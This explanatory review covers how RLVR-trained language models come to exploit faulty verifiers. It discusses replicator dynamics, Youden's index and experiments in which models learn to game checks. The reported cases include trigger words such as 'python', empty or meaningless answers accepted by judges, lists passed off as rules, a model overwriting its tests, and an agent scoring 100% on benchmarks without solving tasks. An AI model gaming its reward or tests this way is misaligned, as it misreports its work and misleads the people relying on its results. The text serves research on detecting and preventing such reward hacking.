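Biologists model natural selection with the replicator equation, which also describes a search that copies outputs in proportion to how often a verifier accepts them. Suppose a source produces several kinds of output. Kind *i* makes up a share *x*ᵢ of all outputs, and the verifier accepts a fraction *a*ᵢ of that kind. Its share in the next generation is

*x*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ / ā,

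where ā is the average acceptance rate of all outputs. If the process runs in many small steps instead of separate generations, the equation becomes

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − ā).

A kind of output becomes more common if the verifier accepts it more often than the average output, and less common if the verifier accepts it less often, whether or not it is correct. The average acceptance rate rises as kinds with high acceptance rates spread, so a kind that was above average at first may later fall below it.

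Suppose the verifier accepts exactly the 30% of honest attempts that are right, and one output in a million is an exploit that always passes. Each generation multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest attempts by 1/0.3, or about 3.33, so exploits are as common as honest attempts after about 12 generations.

| Generation | Exploits | All outputs that pass | Right outputs | False acceptance rate α |
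|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 30% | 30% | 0.00014% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 30% | 30% | 0.06% |
| 8 | 1.5% | 31% | 30% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 14% | 40% | 26% | 19% |
| 12 | 65% | 76% | 10% | 73% |
| 15 | 98.6% | 99% | 0.4% | 99% |

For eight generations, little seems to change. Then the acceptance rate rises sharply, which looks like a breakthrough, while correct outputs almost disappear. The verifier stays the same, but α goes from about one in 700,000 to 99% because the mix of wrong outputs changes. If the verifier had only filtered outputs from the original source, it would have accepted just one exploit for every 300,000 correct answers.

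The exploit's initial rarity matters less than its advantage over honest attempts. If the verifier accepts 30% of honest attempts, an exploit that starts at one in a million catches up after 12 generations, and one that starts at one in a billion catches up after about 17. Raising the acceptance rate for honest attempts to 90% increases the time for the one-in-a-million exploit to about 131 generations.

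The example assumes that offspring always behave like their parents and that honest attempts never improve. If the search makes honest attempts better, the exploit's advantage shrinks. The exploit also has to exist, and a population of 1,000 will probably not contain a one-in-a-million exploit at the start, so the search would have to find it by chance later.

### A slower start in policy-gradient training

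RLVR uses policy gradient methods to adjust the model's parameters instead of copying outputs. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out the average effect of these adjustments for Group Relative Policy Optimization.

In their model, a rare behaviour grows at a rate proportional to the square of its share, whereas in the replicator equation the rate is proportional to the share itself. One factor of the share arises because the model being trained has to produce the behaviour before training can reinforce it, and the other because a given change in the parameters barely moves a probability close to zero.

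This makes the start much slower and the end much more abrupt. If the exploit in the example grew this way, going from one in a million to one in 100,000 would take 90% of the time needed to reach 10%, compared with 20% under the replicator equation. Going from 1% to 50% would take about a ten-thousandth of the total time needed to reach 50%, compared with a third under the replicator equation.

These are averages, and a real run moves in jumps because it uses a limited number of samples. The main runs by Egashira and colleagues had 500 steps with 256 outputs each, or 128,000 outputs. A model that produces an exploit once in a million outputs has only a 12% chance of producing it in such a run, unless training changes that rate.

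When an exploit turns up, its weight depends on how many other answers in its group pass. The weight is about +2.65 if the exploit is the only one of eight answers to pass, but only +0.38 if six of the other seven also pass. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on tasks where the model rarely finds a right answer.

### How Youden's index sets the direction

Rad and colleagues wanted to know whether verifier errors only slow training down or also change where it ends up. They treated the errors as random. If *w* is the share of wrong outputs for a task, their equation is

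d*w*/d*t* = −η(*J*/σ) *w*²(1 − *w*)².

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Youden's index *J* is the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers, and *J*/σ is the difference in weight. The factor *w*²(1 − *w*)² is largest when half of the outputs are wrong and approaches zero as the outputs become all right or all wrong.

All the other factors are positive, so the sign of *J* determines how the share of wrong outputs changes. The share falls towards zero if *J* is positive, drifts at random if *J* is zero, and rises towards 100% if *J* is negative. In this model, a verifier with many random errors but a positive *J* leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect one, but training takes longer, roughly twice as long when *J* = 0.5. The exception is a task that the model never solves, because training has no right answer to reinforce.

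To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python tasks for 1,410 steps, in groups of eight programs per task. They randomly changed the test verdicts to produce chosen values of α and β, and measured accuracy on 594 other tasks, of which the model solved 12.8% before training. The table gives averages over five runs.

| α | β | *J* | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
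| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction matches the prediction in every row. The experiment can't show that final accuracy would be the same for every positive *J*, because the runs with more errors were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from these runs where accuracy would settle.

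In the two rows with *J* = 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. The equation can explain this through σ. When most outputs are wrong, false acceptances reward many of them, which raises σ and narrows the weight gap between right and wrong answers. At the model's initial accuracy, *J*/σ is about 1.56 with false rejections alone and 0.68 with false acceptances alone. The paper instead links the difference to its predictions for the end of training, but those predict faster progress without false rejections, which is the opposite of what happened.

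Accuracy in the last row collapsed much faster than the equation suggests. With *J* = −0.1, it should initially have changed about a fifteenth as fast as in error-free training, but it fell by 12.6 points while error-free training gained 8.0. One possible reason is that failing models wrote longer outputs. The training software gave zero reward to any output over the length limit, which would have made *J* lower than intended.

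Other training setups also make random errors more harmful. Many add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that the share of wrong outputs then settles at a level between 0% and 100% that depends on *J*, so verifier errors affect final accuracy as well as speed. Gupta and Joshi cite a study led by El Mansouri that used such a penalty and a fixed amount of training. Random errors in that study lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

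Whether training collapses can depend on the model, even when *J* is clearly positive. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, which the survey also covers, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with reversed verdicts on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training without errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with reversed verdicts on only 30% of the questions, where *J* was 0.4.

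### One exploit among the wrong answers

The equation for *w* assumes that the verifier accepts all wrong outputs at the same rate, so no wrong output has an advantage over another. The model predicts that wrong outputs will be more evenly spread over different kinds as they become rarer. An exploit breaks the equal-rate assumption because it passes far more often than other wrong outputs, so the average α rises as the exploit spreads.

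Suppose 20% of outputs are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of them. One output in a million is an exploit that always passes, and the verifier rejects every other wrong output. *J* is 0.9, which seems excellent. If outputs reproduce in proportion to acceptance, the share of wrong outputs falls from 80% to less than one in 100,000 after one generation.

But the exploit is now the only wrong output left, so α is 1 and *J* is −0.1. The ratio of exploits to right answers grows by a factor of 1/0.9 in each further generation, and after 116 generations exploits outnumber right answers. The share of wrong outputs has fallen from 80% to almost zero and then risen past 50%, all with the same verifier.

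The second rise happens only because the verifier rejects some right answers. If it rejected none (β = 0), exploits and right answers would pass equally often, and their ratio would stay at five to a million. Exploits become more common relative to right answers when they pass more often, so a verifier's false rejections can help its false acceptances spread.

Rad and colleagues allow error rates to change during training and say that their equation gives the direction at each moment. A value of *J* measured before training may therefore have the wrong sign later on. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a matching theory for exploitable errors in this kind of training the largest gap in the field.

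### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses exploits directly, but with a simpler training rule. In its model, the parameters always move in the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest, without sampling noise or division by σ. The verifier stays fixed and never rejects a right answer.

Let *a* be the acceptance rate and *s* the wrong share of the accepted outputs. The share of all outputs that are right is then *a*(1 − *s*), and it changes at the rate

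(1 − *s*) d*a*/d*t* − *a* d*s*/d*t*.

The first term is the gain in right outputs from rising acceptance. The second is the loss from a growing proportion of exploits among the outputs that pass. Proposition 3.1 of the paper states that training passes through two points between which reward rises and correctness falls exactly when, at some moment,

*a* d*s*/d*t* > (1 − *s*) d*a*/d*t*.

For example, suppose the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60%, and 20% of accepted outputs are wrong at the start. At first, 40% of all outputs are right. If the wrong share of accepted outputs rises to 30%, right outputs increase to 42%, so the model has improved even though exploits have become more common. If the wrong share rises to 40%, right outputs fall to 36%. Right outputs stay at 40% if the wrong share rises to one third.

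The inequality mostly restates the condition that correctness is falling. The proof also shows that, under this training rule, correctness can fall only while reward rises. Someone who watches only the reward therefore sees progress whether correctness is rising or falling. The inequality can't serve as a warning either, because checking it requires knowing which accepted outputs are wrong.

When right answers and exploits both always pass, they earn the same reward, but training may still favour one of them. Moya and colleagues work out a case with one right output, one exploit and one output that fails, each with its own adjustable parameter. In this case, training increases the ratio of the more common passing output to the other. If 30% of outputs are exploits and 20% are right, the ratio of exploits to right outputs rises above 3 to 2. In the replicator equation, that ratio would stay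 constant.

Exploits don't always have to start in the majority. In a small simulated decision problem, the effect of training depended on the initial wrong share. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the start.

In another experiment, a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, was trained to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were right. Copying the hint was presumably easier to learn than applying the rules, which would explain why the model copied it even though correct answers earned the same reward.

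This exploit was not rare when reinforcement learning began, because the researchers had already trained the model on examples in which 30% of the answers were exploits. The experiment shows how completely an exploit the model has already learned can dominate its answers, but not how an exploit first becomes established.

### Injected errors in decimal sums

Egashira and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of random and systematic verifier errors. They used decimal sums, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a computer can check these without error. This let them add chosen faults to a perfect verifier and track true accuracy throughout training. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization, sampling four answers per problem.

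Some faults were random, with a false acceptance or false rejection rate of 20% or 50%. The systematic faults depended on the output:

- One verifier rejected right answers that contained a common formatting mark, and another rejected right answers without it.
- Two verifiers accepted wrong numbers that were close enough to the right one, with a relative error below 10% or below 100%.
- Two verifiers accepted any output that contained a trigger word, which was "Certainly" for one and "python" for the other.

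The table shows pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right, on 500 new problems.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random false acceptances, 20% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random false acceptances, 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random false rejections, 20% | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Random false rejections, 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
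| Rejects answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects answers without the mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts relative errors below 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts relative errors below 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts anything with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. Qwen always finished within 3.4 points of error-free training. OLMo did noticeably worse in some runs, such as the one with 50% random false rejections, so 500 steps were not always enough to overcome the delay.

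A model could still learn even when the verifier rejected almost every right answer. One verifier rejected every right answer written in English, so β was close to 1 at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to add repeated English words that misled the language detector. For both models, β then fell quickly and accuracy improved, though later than with the formatting faults. Egashira and colleagues point out that a model can't work around a verifier that rejects every answer in some subject area. The model then gets no useful signal there, whatever it writes.

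Systematic false acceptances did far more damage. With the verifiers that accepted near misses, accuracy rose for a while and then levelled off. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so α was almost 1. In most groups, all four answers then earned the same reward, which left almost no training signal. A random α of 50% did much less damage because the model could not raise it.

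The average α at the start also did not predict which fault would be worse. The researchers halved the range of accepted near misses by accepting only numbers above the right answer, or only numbers below it. Initial α was lower than with the full range, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because a one-sided range rewards the model for systematically overestimating or underestimating.

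The main pattern held in three repetitions, with two other training algorithms, and for the larger OLMo3-32B. Exploits had less effect when they were hard to trigger. When the verifier accepted wrong answers only if their length was within a certain range, α mostly stayed below 30% and training was merely slower. All these experiments used one kind of arithmetic problem and artificial faults, whereas the tests and judges used in practice can have several interacting faults.

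### Why one trigger word was much worse than another

The two trigger words earned the same reward, but models used them differently. They put "Certainly" at the start of otherwise ordinary solutions, which were usually right. With "python", they wrote what looked like computer code and then made up its output. Training had reinforced the whole way of answering that went with each word.

The damage also affected how much resampling could help afterwards. Before training, Qwen produced at least one right answer in 16 attempts on 86.2% of the problems. After training with the "Certainly" fault, it did so on 90.0%, almost as many as after error-free training. After training with the "python" fault, it did so on only 4.0%, so even a perfect verifier would have had few right answers to accept.

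Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average weight that outputs containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. Suppose two answers in a group of four are right, so right answers have a weight of +1 and wrong ones −1. The trigger's conditional advantage is +1 if it appears only in the two right answers, 0 if it appears in one right and one wrong answer, and −1 if it appears only in the two wrong ones.

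To find out when a trigger becomes the usual behaviour, the researchers chose about 60 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's outputs before training. They trained a separate copy of the model for each phrase, with a verifier that accepted any output containing that phrase. Four of the phrases show the different outcomes.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the model did |
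|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | repeated its instructions instead of answering |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | used the phrase in solutions that were mostly right |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | used the phrase in solutions that were mostly right |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | gave right answers without the phrase |

Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse when they were frequent, but rare ones did little harm and became rarer. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, whether they were frequent or rare, because they spread along with the right answers they usually accompanied.

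Gupta and Joshi summarise this by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. The original paper names these two factors but doesn't multiply them, and their product doesn't fit the results for the four phrases. It is −0.017 for the phrase that caused the collapse, −0.008 for the harmless one, and 0.011 and 0.033 for the two that caused plateaus, which puts the harmless phrase between a collapse and a plateau. It works better to use frequency to judge whether the model uses the trigger often enough for training to pick it up, and conditional advantage to judge what else the model does when it uses the trigger.

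It is less clear why the rare, unhelpful phrases disappeared. Egashira and colleagues say that a perfect verifier's reward would not reinforce them, but the faulty verifier rewarded them every time. A likely explanation is that policy-gradient training is slow to increase a behaviour that starts with a 6% share. By the time the behaviour could become common, right answers may pass often enough to remove most of its advantage.

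Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" in these experiments, so its accuracy developed much as it did with an error-free verifier. The same fault can therefore ruin one model without harming another.

### Triggers that work only some of the time

In the main experiments, each trigger always worked. Other experiments used verifiers that accepted wrong answers with "python" only 80% or 50% of the time. At 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, as before, then began to recover after about 100 steps, though it didn't reach the level of error-free training. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the trigger, and training was almost as fast as without errors.

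Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that was too low. This can't be the whole reason, because conditional advantage depends on a perfect verifier's verdicts and not on how often the faulty verifier responds to the trigger. Egashira and colleagues report the result without explaining it.

The replicator equation suggests a simpler explanation. A trigger that works half the time has an advantage over honest attempts only while fewer than half of those attempts are correct. Both models started at about 20% accuracy but could reach 86% or more, so the trigger had an advantage only early in training, when the models seldom used it. A trigger that works 80% of the time keeps its advantage much longer.

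This would also explain Qwen's partial recovery. If a trigger always works and every output contains it, all outputs pass, so training doesn't favour right answers over wrong ones. If it works only 80% of the time, right answers still pass more often, so training continues to favour them even after most outputs contain the trigger.

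## Do models trained on real tests and judges exploit them?

In the experiments on decimal sums, researchers chose the verifier's faults, and most of those faults worked on every problem. Faults in ordinary tests and judges arise by accident. A model's outputs may never trigger them, or each fault may work on only one task, so the model won't necessarily learn to exploit them.

### A test suite with natural gaps

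Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found little harm from such faults. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 more. Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks, using the original tests for some copies and only the extra tests for the others. The training was otherwise the same, with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests. Zhang then used extra tests to score all the copies on 292 new tasks from MBPP and HumanEval.

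Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the measure and the criterion before seeing the results. The original tests would count as harmless if the data ruled out a loss of 1.5 percentage points or more on the new tasks, and if false acceptances didn't become more common during training.

The original tests had gaps. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each task, and 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Gupta and Joshi describe this figure as if it were an α, but Zhang's definitions suggest it is a share of the accepted programs, and therefore an apparent wrong share.

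Copies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the others, but solved only 0.20 points fewer of the new tasks (90% confidence interval, 0.74 points fewer to 0.42 points more). Apparent false acceptances made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, not a clear increase. Both parts of the criterion were therefore met.

This null result shows only that these tests did no large damage to a small model in a short run. Training added 1.6 to 2.9 points on the new tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points, which the data barely exclude, would have cancelled a quarter to a half of the gain. The tests might still do harm in a run that taught the model much more.

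Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and later ran both for 800 steps. False acceptances still didn't take over. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because its runs had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise in the main measure.

### Why the wrong programs didn't spread

Some of the apparent false acceptances came from faults in the extra tests. Zhang classified all 2,821 programs from the first model's training that had earned a reward but failed the extra tests, and found that only 47.6% were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as invalid test inputs, time limits or extra tests that rejected correct code. The earlier finding that about half of such programs are wrong comes from this classification, and applies to programs rewarded in training, not to the 15.3% from before training.

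The estimate fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then 47.6% as Zhang added rules for recognising faulty tests. The corresponding shares for the other two models were 45.4% and 62.8%, and the 62.8% figure had the least thorough review.

Training did reward genuine errors. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, so training in those groups reinforced only apparent false acceptances.

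But the errors had little in common. On the task with the largest persistent source of false acceptances, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different. A search for signs of deliberate cheating found none. The programs were ordinary failed attempts that the tests happened to miss, and a case missing from one task's tests is unlikely to help a model pass the tests for another.

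The models also made these mistakes before training. Zhang took new samples from the original models on 11 persistent sources of false acceptances. On 9 of them, the typical wrong output was already at least as common as after training among programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones.

The check before training also predicted where false acceptances would occur. On the 77 training tasks it had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Zhang concludes that the tests selected errors the models already made, and that training didn't teach the models to exploit the tests.

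An average over all tasks could still hide some harm. On the 47 new MBPP tasks whose original tests had known gaps, copies trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse than the others. For deepseek-coder, they did 1.4 points better. Zhang treats both results as exploratory.

### A mathematics checker that failed after 450 steps

Huang and colleagues found much more serious exploitation in their mathematics experiments with Qwen2.5-7B. They compared a rule-based checker alone with versions in which a language model also reviewed the answers the checker rejected. To measure true accuracy, they had GPT-4o mark the model's answers to 1,000 training questions at each saved stage of training. GPT-4o's verdicts had agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 200 answers.

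The reward stayed close to GPT-4o's marks throughout, both with the rules alone and when an off-the-shelf model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, reviewed the answers the rules rejected. The collapsed run described earlier used a fine-tuned version of this reviewer. After about 450 steps, its reward jumped but GPT-4o's marks didn't rise with it, because the model being trained had learned to submit a single symbol or a long string of meaningless text.

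The table compares the two reviewers. The wrong share measures the rules and the reviewer together, on a fixed set of answers to problems from the training collection.

| | Off-the-shelf reviewer | Fine-tuned reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right answers that the rules rejected | 49% | 62% |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Accepts meaningless text | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Accepts a lone symbol | 23.6% | 29.5% |
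| Result of training | reward followed accuracy | collapse after about 450 steps |

The wrong shares gave almost no sign that the fine-tuned reviewer would be exploited. Even a direct test with meaningless text would have favoured it, because it accepted such text half as often as the off-the-shelf reviewer did. The off-the-shelf reviewer had the same kinds of weakness, but the model trained with it didn't exploit them. Fine-tuning may have made the reviewer easier to exploit in some way that these tests missed, or one model may have happened to find an exploit that the other never tried.

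The result doesn't mean that more accurate checkers are generally easier to exploit. The fine-tuned reviewer was more accurate than the model it came from, but the larger xVerify model was more accurate still on the same fixed set, and it accepted at most 1.1% of the deceptive answers in each of six main categories. xVerify models give a verdict without writing out any reasoning.

Selecting the best saved version of a model can also hide a collapse. The best version from the collapsed run averaged 58.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, close to the 58.3% from the run with the off-the-shelf reviewer.

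### Judges that accept empty answers

A model can also learn to exploit a judge's tendency to accept answers with no content. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which a language model gave yes-or-no verdicts on answers to mathematics problems. Five of ten training runs collapsed. In those runs, the model being trained mostly gave empty answers, a habit that became fixed within about 170 steps.

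The survey also describes a study led by Zhao in which the judge tended to accept answers that began with a stock phrase introducing some reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of such a phrase.

The ten runs with the yes-or-no judge differed only in their random seeds, yet half of them collapsed, so chance also affected the outcome.

### Lists in place of rules

Models can exploit a checker even if it contains no language model and applies its criterion without error. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a model reads descriptions of several trains and must find a rule that explains which ones go east. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A suitable rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

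The checker tests only whether an answer gives each train the right direction, so it accepts a list such as "train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west", although the task asks for a general rule. Some models wrote such lists openly. Others put the names of individual cars into a statement that looked like a rule.

To detect this, the researchers rename every train and car and check the same answer again. Colours and other properties stay the same, so the task keeps its logical structure, which is why they call the method isomorphic perturbation testing. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it refers to trains that no longer exist. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes before the renaming and fails afterwards.

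The test needs only the model's answer, so it works on commercial models whose internal workings are secret. But it detects only answers that depend on names. A long rule that picked out each eastbound train by its unique combination of cars would pass both checks without capturing any general pattern.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks, including 250 hard ones. The table shows some of the results.

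| Model | Hard tasks solved | Shortcuts on hard tasks | Shortcuts on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

On the hard tasks, high reasoning effort raised the share GPT-5 mini solved from 8% to 44%, but also raised the number of shortcuts it took from 0 to 59.

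Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, since none of the models without that training used any. The comparison is weaker evidence than this suggests. OpenAI hasn't confirmed how it trained the GPT-5 models, so it is an assumption that they were trained with RLVR. Two of the three OLMo models used no shortcuts despite RLVR training, and GPT-5 nano alone produced about three quarters of all the shortcuts. The most informative comparison is between OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training, but for longer in OLMo-3.1's case.

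The researchers also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on these tasks for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy using the original checker and the other using the check with new names.

The first copy scored similarly on both checks until about step 250. Its score from the original checker then kept rising, while its score after renaming levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy's gap stayed close to zero.

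Because only the verifier differed, this is good evidence that the original checker caused the shortcuts, though it comes from just one run per checker with one model. The damage was milder than in the mathematics experiment. The first copy stopped getting better at finding rules but kept the ability it had.

### Why some exploits spread and others don't

In a 2026 project at the University of California, Berkeley, an agent scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving any tasks. This shows that exploits were available, but not how often models use them unprompted. Three conditions help explain when training leads models to use an available exploit regularly.

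First, the model has to produce the exploit during training. Half of the runs with the yes-or-no judge never settled on one. Gupta and Joshi also report a study led by Khalifa in which models could overwrite the tests that scored them, and only two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. But producing false acceptances isn't enough, because Zhang's models produced them from the first step and never began to produce them more often.

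The exploit also has to work on many tasks. With 250 training tasks, an output that passes on every task can earn a reward 250 times per epoch, while a mistake that passes only one task's tests can earn a reward only on that task. Empty answers, meaningless text and lists of trains all work on many questions, but the gaps in MBPP's tests mostly don't carry over from one task to another.

Finally, the exploit has to earn more reward than honest attempts do. In Zhang's experiment, about half of the first model's programs passed the extra tests when it trained on them, so even a perfect exploit would have passed only about twice as often as an ordinary attempt. On the train tasks, the released OLMo-3 7B solved only 1% of the medium tasks and none of the hard ones, whereas a correct list passes every time. But a model that rarely solves the tasks honestly won't necessarily exploit the verifier.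 GPT-4o solved only 1% of the hard tasks and never used a shortcut.

Zhang also points out that MBPP's tests have a positive Youden's index, which means that wrong answers shouldn't spread if the tests' errors are random. That can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned reviewer was also much better than chance on ordinary answers before the model learned to exploit it.

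These comparisons suggest causes but don't isolate them, because the experiments also differed in tasks, training methods and model size. Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, while the trained models in the mathematics and train experiments had about 7 billion. A larger model might find a general exploit in MBPP's tests that Zhang's models missed.

### Errors from stronger models are harder to catch

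A verifier can also become less reliable when no model is exploiting it. In the earlier example, from *Variation in Verification*, a judge's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% when the generator changed from Llama-3.1-8B to the stronger Qwen3-32B. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was marking mathematics solutions without an answer key. The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so the drop wasn't simply a result of the models failing on different problems.

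This is probably because weaker models make more visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. A stronger model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, which leaves fewer signs of it. Another language model that checked the solutions for surface errors found fewer in those from stronger generators.

A higher α doesn't always mean that a larger share of accepted answers is wrong, because a stronger model also gives more right answers. Suppose the weaker model is right half of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 32% of its wrong ones. Then 26% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the stronger model is also right half of the time, and the judge accepts all of its right answers and 83% of its wrong ones, the wrong share is 45%. If the stronger model is right 80% of the time, with the same acceptance rates, the wrong share is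 only 17%. The danger is therefore greatest when people give the stronger model harder questions.

In another experiment, GPT-4o filtered answers from Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B to 181 fairly easy math problems. The larger model was 10.3 points more accurate before filtering, but only 2.5 points more accurate among the answers GPT-4o accepted. Across the models tested, GPT-4o caught fewer errors from the stronger models, so filtering generally helped them less.

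Zhang found a similar pattern with newer models as judges of Python programs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was good at telling correct programs from false acceptances written by the small trained model, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.89. For programs it had written itself, the area was only 0.62, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 0.79 and 0.64 in the same two tests.

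The models don't seem to have been favouring their own programs. When Zhang had each model judge the other's programs, the areas stayed between 0.59 and 0.64. More likely, a strong model's errors are hard for any of these judges to recognise, though the evidence comes from two judges and one benchmark.

The accuracy of rule-based checkers also varies with the generator, but the problem there is false rejections. Huang and colleagues found that a widely used checker accepted about 92% of right answers from two strong reasoning models, a lower share than for weaker models.

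An α measured on a fixed test set can therefore be too low for a stronger model, even if training hasn't made any exploit common. But this evidence compares separate models. Researchers haven't yet measured the effect directly during reinforcement learning, so Gupta and Joshi say only that fixed tests "may" understate the risk.

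## How likely is a surprising result to be an exploit?

The wrong share describes a whole collection of accepted answers, but a user often has to judge one striking result, such as a program that runs a hundred times faster than the version it replaces, or a proof that settles a famous conjecture. The size of the claim is useful evidence of an exploit, because enormous results are rare in honest work and may be easy to produce with an exploit.

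### The odds for one result

The ratio of wrong to right answers from Bayes' rule also works for a particular result:

exploit : honest = P(an exploit yields this result) : P(honest work yields this result)

Each probability is the chance, before an attempt starts, that the attempt will produce this result in that way. The first term should also include innocent measurement errors, since they produce false results.

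Suppose an AI agent is trying to speed up a program. On each attempt, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an exploit that makes the timer show a hundredfold speed-up, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of actually making the program a hundred times faster. If the timer shows a hundredfold speed-up, the odds are 100 to 1 that it comes from an exploit.

The table extends the example to smaller speed-ups. It covers 100,000 attempts and assumes that exploits produce each size equally often.

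| Reported speed-up | Honest results | Exploits | Chance that a result is an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 2 times | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 times | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 times | 1 | 100 | 99% |

A large genuine speed-up is much harder to achieve than a small one, but a large false speed-up can be as easy to produce as a small one. For example, a program that skips its calculation finishes almost at once, whether the calculation would have taken a second or an hour.

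Some false results are limited in size. A program that skips one of five equally long steps can run at most 1.25 times as fast as the full program. Random errors with light tails, such as normal errors, also rarely produce huge false results. A surprisingly large result is evidence of an exploit only if large false results are more common than large honest ones.

The table also shows a risk in checking only the surprising results. A tester who examined every speed-up of ten times or more would find 200 of the 400 exploits but miss the other 200, which are mixed in with 11,000 honest results.

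Sometimes the probability that a correct solution produced the result is zero. If a program has to read 4 gigabytes from a memory that delivers 2,000 gigabytes per second, it needs at least 2 milliseconds. If the old version takes 10 milliseconds, no correct replacement can be more than five times as fast, so a reported hundredfold speed-up must be false.

A large search is likely to produce a surprising result. In the example, 1,000 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one hundredfold speed-up. The odds that a given speed-up is an exploit are still 100 to 1, just as the share of accepted answers that are wrong stays constant over repeated attempts at one task.

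### How checks change the odds

Passing a check multiplies the odds that a result is an exploit by the share of exploits that pass divided by the share of honest results that pass. If a check passes 95% of honest results and 5% of exploits, passing it divides those odds by 19.

| Checks passed | Odds, exploit : honest | Chance of an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 : 1 | 99% |
| One | 5.3 : 1 | 84% |
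| Two | 0.28 : 1 | 22% |
| Three | 0.015 : 1 | 1.4% |

The hundredfold speed-up is still probably false after passing a check that gives the right verdict 95% of the time. For the 1.2-fold speed-up, passing the same check lowers the chance of an exploit from 1% to about 0.05%.

The table assumes the checks are independent, so an exploit that has passed one check still has only a 5% chance of passing the next. If half of the exploits that pass the first check also pass the second, a result that passes both has a 73% chance of being an exploit instead of 22%.

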